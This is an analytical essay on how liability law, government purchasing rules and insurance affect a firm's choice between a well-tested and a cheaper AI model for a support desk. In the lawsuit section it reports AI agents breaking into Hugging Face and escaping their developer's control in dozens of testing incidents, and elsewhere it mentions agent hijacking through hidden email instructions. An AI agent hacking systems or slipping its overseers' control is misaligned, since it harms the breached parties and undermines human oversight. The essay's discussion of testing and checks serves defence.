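Liability can also move risky work to companies that are too poor to be worth suing. In 1973 Allied Chemical, a large American manufacturer, handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Pesticide dust soon covered the plant's floor, and the company was illegally discharging Kepone into a river. Regulators fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then it was worth $32 (Alberini and Austin, 1999, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*).

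*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) looked for the same pattern across the American economy. The study covered hazards such as carcinogens, where workers fall ill long after exposure and a company has time to disappear before anyone sues. Regressions on the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980 linked the growth of liability in the early 1970s to faster entry in hazardous industries. Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that liability might be a poor way to control such hazards.

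Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, accept the finding but conclude that the law could make shareholders pay what the company cannot, if owners can escape damages by putting risky work in a small company. They point out that Ringleb and Wiggins do not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. Entry rates are also indirect evidence, since small firms can enter an industry for many reasons.

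Studies of pollution measure the harm more directly. Alberini and Austin compared toxic spills across American states from 1987 to 1995, as more states adopted strict liability for polluters. Strict liability reduced the severity of spills, but the effect appeared only after they accounted for states with worse spills being more likely to adopt it. They also found signs that firms were passing risky work to smaller companies. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied the effects of a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. The subsidiaries' toxic emissions then rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution control.

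The AI equivalent of Life Sciences would be a start-up that owns almost nothing and either wraps a less-scrutinized model in its own software or hosts it cheaply. It can undercut a richer competitor partly because it has little to lose in court. Buying from it protects a large firm only if the law doesn't hold the large firm liable too. If customers can sue the firm that deployed the agent, and the start-up has no assets, that firm bears the whole loss, so it has good reason to check the start-up's finances as well as its model.

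### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over a network. An injured person can claim against the manufacturer without proving fault, and no contract can limit that right.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A model first sold in the EU before that date, such as Kimi K3, stays under the old rules. But if a software company builds an agent on K3 and first markets it in 2027, the agent would be a new product, and the company would be liable for defects in K3 as a component. Because models last a year or less, most of those on sale should soon fall under the new rules.

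EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member countries to write the rules into national law. A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so if a country missed the deadline, injured people there would have to rely on its existing law. Courts would have to interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they could.

Releasing a model for free does not automatically exempt it from the directive. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is supplied outside a commercial activity, and commercial supply can be free of charge. Moonshot and DeepSeek both sell access to models whose weights they give away, so an injured person could argue that the free release was part of their business. The directive also describes open-source software as having openly shared source code and being free for anyone to use, change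 and redistribute. Many open-weight models do not meet that description because their developers withhold code or restrict large commercial users. A court may also have to decide whether a file of weights alone is software, which counts as a product, or information, which does not.

When the exemption applies, a manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, and the original developer is not. A firm that changes a model enough to alter its risks can become the manufacturer of the changed version. A firm that develops a product only for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. European firms that build agents from downloaded weights may therefore take on a developer's liability without thinking of themselves as developers.

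When a manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If nobody responsible can be identified in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names its supplier within a month. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Someone injured by a Chinese or American model could therefore recover damages from a European company that brought it to market, if that company had the money. These rules help much less when the deploying firm downloaded the weights itself.

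Several rules make liability claims involving AI easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. If a case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove, the claimant may only have to show that a defect was likely. A warning does not make a defective product safe, so Moonshot's notice that K3 can act unexpectedly would not be a complete defence. A company's liability is also not reduced because a hacker exploited a weakness in its product, which matters for agent hijacking. But a developer can escape liability by proving that the best scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, or that the fault lay in the design of the product that used its model.

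The largest gap is in the kinds of harm the directive covers. Individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, such as deleted family photographs. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination. The support desk's worst incident is a leak of customer records, and its most common serious error might be an invented refund policy. Neither would normally give customers a claim under the directive, although they could still use data-protection or contract law. The new rules will therefore affect the choice of model much more for a maker of medical devices or household robots than for a support desk.

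The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims, which can cover a wider range of harms. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National fault rules, which differ by country, still apply.

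### Court cases against deployers and developers

In the best-known ruling on an AI support agent, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The damages were about 650 Canadian dollars, too little to influence any airline's choice of model, but the principle would apply to a larger loss.

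American regulators have taken a similar view of firms that deploy other companies' AI. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition without first checking its accuracy, and of wrongly flagging customers as shoplifters as a result. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. The case concerned accuracy, not alignment, but it shows that a firm can get into legal trouble for not testing a product it bought.

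Courts have also allowed claims against suppliers of AI systems and components. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday, a maker of hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers that rejected him. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over a chatbot that her son had used before his suicide. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. These early rulings decided only whether the cases could proceed, so they do not establish how often such claims will succeed.

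On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, accusing the company of endangering the public and misleading people about safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

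OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

California seeks court orders, repayment of profits and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the defendants would together owe $400,000 in penalties, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted every misled user separately, it could impose an enormous penalty. Orders to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than a penalty of either size.

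The suit concerns a developer's own tests, so it does little to clarify who pays when a customer's agent causes harm. It could still affect what buyers learn about models. Part of the case rests on the difference between OpenAI's public statements about safety and its conduct, and a developer that makes no such statements is harder to accuse of contradicting them. If the suit leads developers to publish less, more models will become less scrutinized. It could also lead them to publish more, since the allegation about 27 disclosed incidents makes partial disclosure look risky too.

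### Whether developers should be liable

A developer can often prevent harm more cheaply than the firms that deploy its model. If 1,000 firms each paid for a $200,000 alignment check of the same model, they would spend $200 million in total. The developer could test the model once and fix a fault for everyone who uses its hosted version. It also knows more about how it trained the model, and it is often richer than the deployers. These are good reasons to make developers liable for harm caused by faults in the model itself, and deployers liable for harm caused by the permissions and instructions they add.

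Critics object that such liability would favour large incumbents. DuPont's experience gives this some support, because it spent $40 million on lawsuits that it won, and few start-ups could afford that. But Shavell's analysis supports the opposite view, because a small developer can lose no more than its own assets, which are far smaller than a large company's. Which effect is larger probably depends on how many weak claims courts allow. The EU has tried to reduce the burden on small software makers by letting larger manufacturers agree not to seek repayment from them. Such an agreement does not affect the injured person's claim.

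The worry that liability would discourage open releases is better supported. American developers such as OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have the most to lose from lawsuits in American courts and could stop publishing weights. Firms could keep using the versions they had already downloaded, but those versions would not be updated. Firms that wanted newer open weights would depend more on foreign developers. American implant makers similarly lost ground to foreign competitors that had better access to materials. A narrower rule could reduce this risk by holding developers liable only for faults that reasonable testing before release would have found.

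Liability that reaches only domestic developers can also widen the price gap. Suppose this liability added five cents per task to the price of the support desk's better-tested model and nothing to the price of a cheaper foreign one. The firm's annual saving from switching would rise from $230,000 to $280,000. If the firm still bore a quarter of each loss, its stopping point would rise from 0.46 added incidents a year to 0.56, so the law would push the firm towards the foreign developer, which can't be sued. If the law also raised the firm's share of each loss to 75%, the stopping point would fall to about 0.19.

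Deployers are therefore the better target for a law meant to influence which model a firm picks, because local courts can reach them wherever the model came from. Those courts can also reach local hosts and importers, but a host with no assets could sell foreign models without fearing a judgment. Governments could require hosts to hold a minimum amount of assets or carry insurance. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such requirements can improve decisions about risk but may also shut out companies with few assets, including some that would have been careful.

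## How purchasing rules and bans change the choice

Liability takes effect only after someone has suffered harm, but a large customer can act before it buys. It can exclude certain products or require sellers to supply evidence about what they sell. It can also make its suppliers pass the same terms on to their own suppliers, so that a rule for one purchase reaches companies the customer has never dealt with. The US government, which spends more than $700 billion a year on contracts, does all three.

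Suppose a new rule bars the government from buying anything from companies that use the support desk's cheaper model. Switching to that model would save the firm $230,000 a year, so the firm should keep the better-tested model if its government contracts bring in more profit than that. At a 10% profit margin, those contracts would have to be worth more than $2.3 million a year. In the first year, migration would cost $150,000 and cut the saving to $80,000, so contracts worth more than $800,000 would be enough.

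A narrower rule might cover only work under a government contract. If government customers send 5% of the firm's million messages, the firm can keep the better-tested model for those 50,000 and move the other 95% to the cheaper one. It then gives up about $11,500 a year in savings and also pays to run two models.

### Huawei and ZTE

In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms manufacturers, threatened American networks. Carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, according to a 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China. Most of these carriers were small and rural, and low prices matter a great deal to them because they have few customers to share the cost of each cell tower.

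In August 2018, six years after the warning, Congress restricted federal purchasing through Section 889 of a defence act. From August 2019, federal agencies could not buy Huawei or ZTE equipment. From August 2020, agencies also could not sign contracts with companies that used it as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one unrelated to the contract.

A rural carrier without federal contracts could ignore Section 889. But many such carriers depended on federal subsidies, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred them from spending that money on Huawei and ZTE products after designating both companies as national security risks in 2020. Congress set up a programme, known as "rip and replace", to pay carriers with up to ten million customers to remove the equipment they had already installed.

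Congress provided $1.9 billion to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, but the FCC approved costs of $4.98 billion. Lightwave's *U.S. Huawei/ZTE replacement program short more than $3 billion* (2022) reported the gap that July, and the FCC was still asking Congress for the money in spring 2024, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC requests more rip-and-replace funding* (2024). In the meantime, carriers could claim only about 39.5% of their approved costs. Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024. The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026, partly with money from a radio spectrum auction (FCC, 2026).

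The removal work was still unfinished in 2026. Most carriers had a deadline of May 8, but by mid-June carriers with two million customers or fewer had certified complete removal for only 53 of their 126 applications, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Most of the other applications had received extensions. Carriers blamed the funding gap, late deliveries, bad weather and a shortage of workers. By the end of May, the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, about 30% of the expected cost.

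The $4.98 billion is the cost of removing the equipment, and nobody knows how much harm the equipment would have done if it had stayed. But the case shows how much harder it is to apply a rule after adoption. The support desk has the same problem on a small scale because of its switching costs. In the first year, government contracts that earn $80,000 are enough to stop it from switching, but it would take contracts that earn more than $380,000 to bring it back afterwards. A government can pay for the move, as Congress eventually did, but firms that expect such a payment have less reason to avoid the risky product in the first place.

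### How far the comparison applies to AI

The two House committees fear that Chinese AI models will follow the same path. They began a joint investigation in April 2026 and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer, Anysphere. They argue that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a cell tower, because anyone can download, adapt and rename it, then build it into another product. Cursor's Composer 2 supports this argument, because its users did not know that it was built on Kimi.

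The comparison is weak in other ways. A telecoms manufacturer keeps access to its equipment for years because it maintains it and sends software updates. Moonshot has no such access to a copy of Kimi K3 on an American company's servers and cannot switch that copy off. Firms also replace models far more often than cell towers. If most models last about a year, a rule that covered only new purchases would remove most excluded models within about two years, without a removal fund. Removal would usually be cheaper too. At the support desk's $150,000 per migration, about 33,000 forced migrations would cost as much as rip and replace.

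A model keeps some of what its developer put into it even when someone else runs it. The committees warn that developers' priorities and assumptions shape how a model behaves, and that ordinary tests may not detect the differences. A fault from training is in every copy, wherever it runs. This is a reason to examine the weights closely, including those of American models.

Purchasing rules also cannot stop people who intend to misuse a model. The committees cite attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban on buying DeepSeek would have kept the banks from using it, but it would not have stopped the attacker from doing so.

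### Whether private buyers follow the government

A purchasing rule would influence the market much more if private firms copied it. The best evidence comes from construction. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) studied Californian cities that required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a private certificate for green buildings. The rules in the main comparison applied only to the cities' own buildings, so private developers could ignore them.

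Cities that adopt such rules tend to be larger, richer and greener than others, so a simple comparison would mislead. From data on 735 cities between 2001 and 2008, Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 adopters with 180 cities of similar size where a similar share of cars were Toyota Priuses, a sign of environmental preferences. After matching, the two groups also looked alike on income, education and other measures. Simcoe and Toffel then estimated

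private LEED registrations = α + β × (years since the city adopted its rule) + controls + error

β was 2.1, meaning 2.1 additional private registrations for each year that a rule had existed. Simcoe and Toffel describe this as a 30% increase, relative to an average of 7.4 registrations per city over the whole period. In cities that bordered an adopter but had no rule of their own, private registrations rose by 12% relative to a separate set of matched cities.

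A second method, which compared trends before and after each rule, found a clear increase in the neighbouring cities, but its estimate for the adopting cities was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The matching also can't rule out differences that the data don't record. The study is good evidence that government rules can spread to private buyers, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is.

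Simcoe and Toffel think the rules worked because government demand gave architects and builders a reason to learn the standard. Until then, developers had been waiting for architects and builders to learn it, while architects and builders had been waiting for customers who wanted it. The number of accredited professionals rose by 22% in adopting cities and 10% in neighbouring ones. The effect was no stronger in greener cities, though it should have been if publicity for the standard had been the main cause.

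Buyers and sellers of AI testing may be waiting for each other in a similar way. Few firms pay for alignment checks, so few evaluators sell them at a price a medium-sized firm could afford. A government that required these checks would help create a market that private firms could then use.

But Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where the government buys a small share of the product or where private buyers gain little directly. Federal, state and local governments accounted for about 26% of spending on building maintenance and repair, but probably account for much less of the spending on AI models. Owners of certified buildings could also charge 3% to 5% more rent, while a firm with a well-aligned model has no comparable reward because its customers can't see the difference. The cities could also name an existing certificate in their rules, but alignment has no equally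 accepted certificate.

### What FedRAMP costs suppliers

When a government demands evidence, suppliers need time and money to produce it. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011, checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. Under its original process, a provider documents its security controls, pays an independent assessor and usually finds an agency to sponsor its application. Other agencies can then rely on the same assessment. By April 2023, FedRAMP had approved 300 services, and the 24 largest agencies had used its authorizations 1,478 times, an average of about five uses per service.

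GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, asked 13 providers what authorization had cost them. Eight gave estimates, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million. These figures are only a rough guide because the providers counted different things. One small business put its total at $3 million. A vendor earning 5 cents per task would have to handle 60 million federal tasks to recover that amount. Four providers, two of them small businesses, said it was hard to find a sponsor because agencies that wanted a service didn't want to pay for its assessment.

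FedRAMP (2025) said its programme was "in crisis" in late 2024. Final authorization took more than a year and sometimes nearly two, and only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. Providers often built separate government versions of their products, which FedRAMP considers less effective and more expensive than the commercial ones. Separate versions also make it less likely that a rule for government buyers will improve the products other customers get. An official said in GovCIO Media's *GSA Reports Progress Following FedRAMP 20x Launch* that many providers stayed away from federal contracts.

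Such delays would be worse for AI. A trade group complained in 2023 that FedRAMP took 4 to 12 months to approve a significant change to a service. If replacing a model counted as a significant change, an agency might get permission to use a model just as its developer retired it. Strict approval rules could leave agencies using older models with known faults.

FedRAMP has since cut its final review to under 30 days and built a more automated process called 20x. 20x does not require a sponsor, according to FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026). In August 2025, FedRAMP also created a priority lane for AI chat services. To qualify, a service had to be in demand within government and belong to an existing federal purchasing scheme (GSA, 2025). These conditions probably help well-known suppliers most.

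FedRAMP checks whether a service protects its data and systems, but not whether a model behaves well when an email contains hidden instructions. Its rules have also exempted private systems that run entirely inside federal facilities, so an agency could avoid the review by downloading a model and running it on its own machines.

### What governments require of AI

By late 2026 the US government had several rules on buying AI, and most of them tested something other than alignment.

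| Rule | Status | Whom it covers | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek bans on government devices | In force in several US states and other countries | Public employees | Origin and data handling |
| Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act | Law since December 2025 | The Defense Department and its contractors | Origin |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Bill | Federal agencies | Origin |
| White House memorandum on buying AI | In force since 2025 | Federal agencies | Data handling, competition and American origin |
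| White House memorandum on using AI | In force since 2025 | Federal agencies | Performance and risk in "high-impact" uses |
| White House memorandum on "unbiased AI" | In force since December 2025 | Agencies buying language models | Political neutrality |
| CAISI's agreement with the GSA | Signed in March 2026 | Agencies that use a shared AI platform | Performance, security and functionality |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion | Private companies | Origin |

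Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025, and Australia did the same for its federal government. Such bans mostly concern DeepSeek's own app and service, which send text to China. They work well against that risk, but the risk does not arise when an agency runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers.

AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* describes the defence act, signed on December 18, 2025, as the most comprehensive such act on AI so far. Section 1532 orders the Defense Department to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems and bars contractors from using them in work for the department, with exceptions for purposes such as research. Contractors can still use DeepSeek for other customers, so this rule is closer to the support desk's narrow rule than to the second stage of Section 889.

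The No Adversarial AI Act would have a federal council publish a list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would bar all federal agencies from using it, according to Akin's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act*. Agencies could make exceptions for testing, research and some critical work. The ban would depend on a model's country of origin rather than its test results, so the bill would not stop agencies from using an untested American model. Digital Policy Alert's *Public procurement regulation in No Adversarial AI Act (HR 4142)* lists the bill, introduced in June 2025, as still under deliberation.

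The three White House memoranda cover more than origin. One directs agencies to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to favour American products. Another requires agencies to test AI before using it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. This comes closest to requiring alignment checks, but each agency decides what to test, and the rule usually wouldn't cover an ordinary support desk.

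The memorandum on "unbiased AI" carries out President Donald Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". Agencies' contracts must require language models to be truthful and politically neutral. A model could meet both conditions and still give customer records to an attacker. The memorandum also tells agencies to ask sellers for documents such as a system card. This request may do more than the neutrality rule to help buyers who care about alignment, because it gives developers that publish little a reason to document their models.

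CAISI agreed in March 2026 to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for the government, evaluate models on its USAi platform. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help agencies assess models' "performance, security, and functionality" in their real work, both before and after adoption. The security assessments could include agent hijacking, which CAISI has already measured in DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models. The announcement does not mention alignment and sets no minimum score, so the agreement does not oblige agencies to reject a model that does badly.

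The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put models on the market, whoever the buyer is. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, even if they release the weights. For public purchases, the European Commission offers optional template clauses for contracts, covering matters such as data and human oversight. In Britain, a law in force since February 2025 lets ministers ban suppliers from public contracts on national security grounds, so a supplier could be banned even if its model behaves well.

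### Proposals that reach private firms

By late 2026, the United States had no general ban on private use of Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reported in July that officials were considering purchasing restrictions and security warnings to discourage their use. The Commerce Department had also looked at adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. By October, it had added none over the copying of American models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

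Adding a laboratory to the Entity List would not by itself stop firms from downloading its weights, because the list mainly restricts what Americans may export to a company. Z.ai was already on the list when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model, to investigate the break-in Hugging Face had suffered. A listing could, however, make paid dealings with a laboratory riskier.

The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* cites a November Reuters report that the administration was considering making companies publish their use of Chinese models on their websites. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer-service agent. The company said it relied overwhelmingly on American models and ran the few Chinese ones only through approved American providers. Disclosure would discourage a firm like the support desk from using a Chinese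 model if the firm expected to lose customers worth more than $230,000 a year in profit. But if the notice named only the model's country, those customers would not learn how the model behaves or who hosts it.

The House committees want further restrictions, and their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also propose an AI "bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This could be useful even without a ban, because buyers could look up tests of the underlying model, whether Chinese or American.

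### When the government excluded a well-tested supplier

The US government has also used its purchasing power against Anthropic, the developer with the highest grade in the AI Safety Index. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets it keep the company out of sensitive contracts. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, 2026. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

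The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

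The government has a serious argument that an army should worry if a supplier can change or restrict its software during a conflict. But a developer also needs this ability to maintain its safeguards. A buyer that treats the ability as a risk will prefer a model whose weights it can download and control. It may therefore choose an open-weight model that nobody has examined over a closed model with years of published evidence. A defence contractor that dropped Claude because of the designation might end up with a model it knows less about.

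### Whether bans protect incumbents

Critics of bans on Chinese models say that they mainly protect expensive American developers. Mark Minevich, who invests in and advises start-ups, calls a ban "a tariff on your own developers" (Minevich (2026), in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here*). Under a ban, the support desk could no longer save $230,000 a year. Established developers would benefit from having fewer cheap rivals, since they would have less reason to cut prices. Axios noted that the valuations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned share offerings also depend on frontier AI remaining scarce and lucrative.

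The design of the rules also supports the critics, because a government seeking evidence of safe behaviour would choose a test other than origin. A rule based on origin would exclude DeepSeek V4 Pro, despite its 84-page outside assessment, and admit Grok 4.5, whose developer received an F.

Defenders can answer that origin matters for reasons behavioural tests don't capture. A government can pressure companies under its control, and a deliberately hidden fault might not appear in any test. The House committees also argue that state funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses, so their low prices partly reflect a policy of making other countries dependent. If the subsidies ended, firms that had built on these models could face higher prices or no new versions. Minevich himself accepts restrictions for sensitive government and defence work.

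The Huawei ban is also a poor example of protecting domestic incumbents, because Huawei's largest rivals, Ericsson and Nokia, were Swedish and Finnish. In AI, the likely winners from a ban are American, but they include developers of cheap open-weight models as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

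How much a ban costs buyers depends on those alternatives. Suppose an American open-weight model did the support desk's work for 20 cents a task and matched the Chinese model's 92% success rate. The firm would still save $130,000 a year by leaving its current supplier, so a ban on the Chinese model would cost it $100,000 a year instead of $230,000.

The charge of protectionism is strongest against a broad ban on private use, because many private tasks have low stakes. It is weaker against a rule limited to military systems or power grids, where a single hidden fault could do enormous damage. Requiring suppliers to provide evidence about their models, instead of restricting models by country of origin, would not fully answer the charge. The cost of producing evidence can also keep small suppliers out, as it has under FedRAMP. Governments could lower that barrier by paying for some of the tests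 themselves and publishing the results, as CAISI already does for several open-weight models.

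## How insurance changes the choice

An insurer that misjudges a model pays the resulting claims, so it has a financial reason to find out how the model behaves. A government has less incentive to be careful because it loses nothing directly if it publishes a careless test. The insurer can also reflect what it learns in the premium, which the support desk's manager would find easier to use than an 84-page safety report. The cheaper model would lose its cost advantage if it added more than $230,000 a year to the firm's premium, or if using it voided cover worth that much.

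### How an insurer sets a premium

An insurer first estimates how often a loss will happen and how much it will cost. For AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a formula that amounts to

premium = (chance of a loss × average cost × amount of use × adjustments) / (1 − margin)

The adjustments reflect the system's design, the customer's industry and the possibility that many customers will claim at once. The margin is the share of the premium that the insurer keeps. The insurer may also require precautions, inspect the customer's systems, and exclude losses it cannot price. It then learns from claims where its estimates were wrong and changes its prices and conditions. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in this market.

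The support desk bears $500,000 of the cost of each serious incident. If the cheaper model adds 0.3 incidents a year, it adds $150,000 to the insurer's expected claims. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums in claims, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). At 60%, the premium would rise by $250,000, and switching would no longer save the firm money. Without insurance, the firm would have switched, and it could still choose to switch and go uninsured.

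### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the loss. If the insurer charged the same premium for either model and paid every claim in full, the firm would save $230,000 by switching and pay nothing for any of the additional incidents.

Insurers respond partly with deductibles, under which the policyholder pays the first part of each loss. The table shows how different arrangements change the support desk's stopping point. If switching models would add more incidents a year than that number, the desk would keep the better-tested model.

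| Arrangement | Stopping point |
|---|---|
| No insurance | 0.46 |
| Same premium for both models, full cover | None |
| Same premium for both models, $100,000 deductible | 2.3 |
| Premium based on the model, full cover | 0.28 |

A deductible of this size helps, but the firm would still accept a very dangerous model. Coinsurance, where the firm pays a share of every loss, would have the same effect here at a 20% share. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) concludes that coinsurance reduces both moral hazard and expected claims. It also warns that insured firms may use agents for higher-stakes work and that full cover can lead providers to invest less in safety.

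Only the last arrangement makes the firm more careful than it would be without insurance, and it requires the insurer to know how the models differ. An inspector could send the agent malicious emails, read its logs and check which records it can open. An insurer with 500 customers on one model could test it once for $200,000, or $400 per customer, but would still have to check each customer's permissions and harness.

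Trout cites a study of American drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once monitoring started. Monitoring by insurers can therefore attract careful customers as well as make them more careful.

Even 0.28 is well above 0.115, the rate at which switching starts to harm society, because the premium reflects only the firm's share of each loss. A law that made firms liable for more of the harm would also raise the premium.

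### Steam boilers

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company was founded in Connecticut in 1866, a year after the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. Hartford's engineers inspected a boiler before the company insured it and returned regularly afterwards. Owners who ignored the engineers' advice risked losing their insurance.

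Insurance alone did not end boiler explosions. By 1910, more than four decades after Hartford began, the United States had 1,300 to 1,400 a year, according to an often-repeated count. That count is a poor guide to the risk of any one boiler, because industry had installed far more boilers by then and Hartford insured only some of them.

In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state then wrote binding rules for boilers, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a model code in 1915 that other states adopted. Explosions later became much rarer, though better steel, welding and the move from steam engines to electric motors also helped. Insurance engineers contributed to the codes, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement would have happened without them.

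Similar doubts apply to other industrial machinery. Trout and colleagues credit insurers' inspectors with helping to halve injury rates between 1926 and 1945, but technology was improving in the same years, and new laws had recently made employers insure their workers.

A boiler is also easier to inspect than an AI model. An engineer can measure corrosion and knows roughly how fast it spreads, so one inspection is a reasonable guide to the boiler's condition over the next few months. An inspection of an AI model may not stay useful that long, because the firm can replace the model the next day.

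### Cyber insurance before and after ransomware

Cyber insurance pays for losses from data theft and ransomware, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand money. For years, insurers relied on annual questionnaires, which customers often answered incorrectly. Insurers also found it hard to insist on better security because customers could go to a less demanding competitor. The business was still profitable. In 2017, claims took up 32.4% of American insurers' premiums, despite two large international attacks that year.

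The loss ratio for cyber insurance, the share of premiums that insurers spend on claims, was about 67% by 2020, according to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, and it stayed near that level in 2021. Insurers raised prices, and the broker Marsh reported that American cyber insurance prices were 130% higher in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. Insurers also began to demand specific protections, especially multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Many firms still lacked it. Microsoft reported that only 22% of the organisations using its Azure Active Directory login service had strong authentication in December 2021.

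Loss ratios and premiums later returned to roughly their earlier levels. The new requirements may have contributed, but the timing does not prove it. Trout attributes the surge mainly to the pandemic, when criminals took advantage of the shift to working from home, so losses might have fallen without the requirements. Trout and colleagues argue that common minimum standards could have spread multi-factor authentication much earlier and made the surge smaller. Software companies and regulators were also promoting multi-factor authentication, so insurers were not solely responsible for its spread.

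Cyber insurers now offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. For a 25% discount to match the support desk's $230,000 saving, the desk's full premium would have to be $920,000, nearly twice what the desk pays for the better-tested model. Nuclear insurers' premiums can differ by about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports, but even a 40% discount would match the saving only if the full premium were $575,000. An insurer's requirement can influence a firm far more than a discount, because a firm that fails to meet it loses the whole policy, and perhaps customers who insist that their suppliers carry insurance.

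### Insurers as private regulators

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can do much of a regulator's work. Insurers set standards, watch behaviour and reward safer choices, and they often have better information than either the government or the customer. They also gain from preventing accidents, because any reduction in claims after they sell a policy is profit, and lower premiums attract more customers.

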